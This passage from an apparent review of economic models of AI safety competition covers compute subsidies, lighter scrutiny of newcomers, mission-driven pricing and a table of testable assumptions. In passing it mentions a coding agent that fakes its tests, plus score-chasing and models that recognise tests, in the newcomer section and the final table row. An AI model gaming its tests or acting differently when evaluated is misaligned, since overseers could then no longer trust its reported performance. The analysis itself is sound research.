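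The effect of helping a careful firm depends on what makes it careful. It may be careful because it would lose more in a disaster. Jensen and colleagues model two firms, one of which would lose twice as much as the other in a disaster, and a subsidy that halves the price of computing power for one of them. In many cases, subsidising the less careful firm makes the outcome safer.

The rival's response explains this. When the careful firm gets the subsidy, the other falls behind and cuts back on safety to keep up, and the careful firm's extra safety work may not make up for that. When the less careful firm gets it, that firm is under a little less pressure to compete, and the careful firm, though now behind, won't sacrifice much safety to catch up. But the better choice can change with the productivity assumptions. In one example, it was the less careful firm at every value of θ. With safety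 work ten times as productive and performance work half as productive, it was the careful firm when θ was high.

A firm can also be careful because it believes that safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the firms' beliefs are far enough apart, subsidising the careful firm is safer, because its rival thinks that safety takes almost no effort. If the difference in beliefs is small, subsidising the careful firm can be the worse choice. If either firm can cause a disaster, even a large difference doesn't guarantee that subsidising the careful firm is safer.

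A very large subsidy to any one firm works in the main model, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on safety. A modest subsidy may have the opposite effect, so a government can't assume that a smaller subsidy would also help. Jensen and colleagues reached these conclusions by computing equilibria for many combinations of parameter values, not by proving them, so there could be exceptions between the values they tried. They also assume that firms want to win, so a public laboratory that cared only about safety would respond differently.

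### Rivals that face less scrutiny

An established company may have to meet a higher safety standard than a new one, because regulators and journalists watch it more closely. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) ask how much data the new company then needs to match the established one. They represent AI systems with simple statistical models, which each company trains partly on the best answers for performance and partly on the best answers for safety. A company damages its reputation if its safety errors exceed a limit, and the limit is stricter for the established company.

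A newcomer with no safety limit can overtake an established company even if that company has infinite data. The established company's safety training keeps its model from performing its best, and more data can't remove that loss. The newcomer doesn't have this loss, so it only needs enough data to bring its ordinary errors below the established company's loss.

With finite data, the newcomer's advantage grows as the established company gets bigger. While the established company is small, the newcomer needs about as much data as its rival. Using a rate of improvement measured for language models, Jagadeesan and colleagues find a middle range where a tenfold increase in the established company's data raises the amount the newcomer needs only about 5.6-fold. Beyond that range, the amount the newcomer needs stops growing, however much data the established company adds.

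The newcomer's advantage shrinks quickly as the two limits converge. If the established company has infinite data, halving the gap between the limits multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about eight at first, and by 15 or more when the limits are closer. The advantage also shrinks when the safest answers are similar to the best-performing ones, as they are for a coding agent that fakes its tests.

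This disadvantage differs from the one in the benchmark, where the firm that starts behind invests less because it expects to lose. Here the leader bears most of the cost of alignment, and customers who judge systems only by performance may leave it for a less careful rival. The model fixes each company's safety limit in advance, so it measures how easily new companies can enter, not how much alignment firms would choose. It does suggest that a rule applying only to the largest developers can help new companies partly by letting them be less safe.

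### Does a social mission change the answer?

OpenAI and Anthropic both claim to pursue more than profit. In *Price of Intelligence*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) ask how a firm that meant such claims would price its AI. (Restrepo sits on an Anthropic advisory council.) They assume the AI is well aligned, so they don't study alignment spending directly. But a firm's prices affect what it gains from a better system.

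A monopolist that wants only profit follows Lerner's rule and sets its price so that the share that is profit equals 1/ε, where ε measures how strongly demand falls when the price rises. For a socially minded firm, the share is M/ε, where M reflects the firm's social concerns. Concern for users lowers M below 1, because a lower price lets more people benefit. Concern for workers whom the AI would displace can raise M above 1, at least until they have moved to other jobs.

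Lehr and Restrepo calculate prices in each of 525 American occupations for a hypothetical AI that does a worker's job at half the cost. A profit-seeking firm adds about 32% to its cost in the short run and 50% in the long run. A firm that would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for everyone adds about 15% in the short run and 20% in the long run. A firm that cares about profit and stable employment but not about users charges more than the profit-seeking firm in the short run.

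Suppose both firms in the benchmark have such a mission and value a dollar of benefit to anyone else at 50 cents. Alignment in the winning system spares outsiders $4 million per unit, as before. If the winner still charges its full margin, it counts $10 million per unit for itself and $2 million for outsiders, so each firm invests 0.6. This is closer to the best level of 0.7 than the 0.5 that profit-seeking firms choose. But if the winner passes 60% of its margin on to customers, it counts only $4 million for itself, $3 million for customers and $2 million for outsiders, so each firm invests 0.45, less than profit-seeking firms would.

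In this example, a low price does nothing to offset that loss, because every customer would buy at the full price anyway. In the model by Lehr and Restrepo, a low price brings in users who would otherwise go without. Their case for a low price also weakens as competition increases, because competition itself lowers prices.

A mission also affects how fast firms go. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that firms that take into account even part of other people's losses can sustain a slower pace under a wider range of conditions. But a firm that distrusts its rival's aims may race harder for the public's sake, so knowing that a firm is sincere about its mission isn't enough to predict whether the mission will make it speed up or slow down.

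### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Some of these assumptions describe ordinary business behaviour that researchers could measure, but others concern rare disasters or firms' private motives, for which good data may never exist. The table also includes two assumptions from earlier sections, about how value rises with alignment and how precise the tests are.

| Assumption | Models | Direction of the effect | Could evidence settle it? |
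|---|---|---|---|
| What the winner earns, and for what | Benchmark, fixed-prize version, race models | A larger prize raises investment if alignment helps a firm win and lowers it if alignment slows the firm down | Largely, from contracts and from how sales change after delays and alignment improvements |
| Who bears the harm | Benchmark with harm to outsiders | Firms invest too little, and the gap is wider if losing systems can also do harm | For common accidents, from claims and incident records, but not for catastrophes |
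| Whose system can cause a disaster | Polborn; Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Extra firms reduce recklessness if the most reckless system decides, and increase it if only the winner's matters | Partly, since experiments can test behaviour but not where a real disaster would start |
| How deployers respond to a less safe base model | Laufer and colleagues; Tsoy | A weak standard for deployers lowers safety if they add a fixed amount, and has no effect if they already fill the gap | Yes, from safety spending before and after a rule takes effect |
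| How fast safety and performance grow with computing power | Jensen and colleagues | Cheaper computing power lowers safety when better systems are much harder to make safe, and otherwise raises it | Partly, from training experiments, if the safety measure is sound |
| Whether rivals face equal scrutiny | Jagadeesan and colleagues | Weaker scrutiny lets a newcomer catch up with less data | Yes, by comparing firms just above and below a legal size limit |
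| What firms want | Lehr and Restrepo; benchmark with a social mission | Concern for others raises investment, but passing the margin on to customers can more than cancel this | Only indirectly, from choices that cost a firm money |
| How value rises with alignment | Kremer; the threshold example | Thresholds and long chains of tasks favour one large investment over many small ones | Yes, from what customers pay at different levels of reliability |
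| How precise tests are | Holmström; Choi and colleagues | Noise lowers investment, but a more precise test may increase score-chasing or leave early release unchanged | Partly, by comparing scores with later behaviour, though models that recognise tests make this harder |
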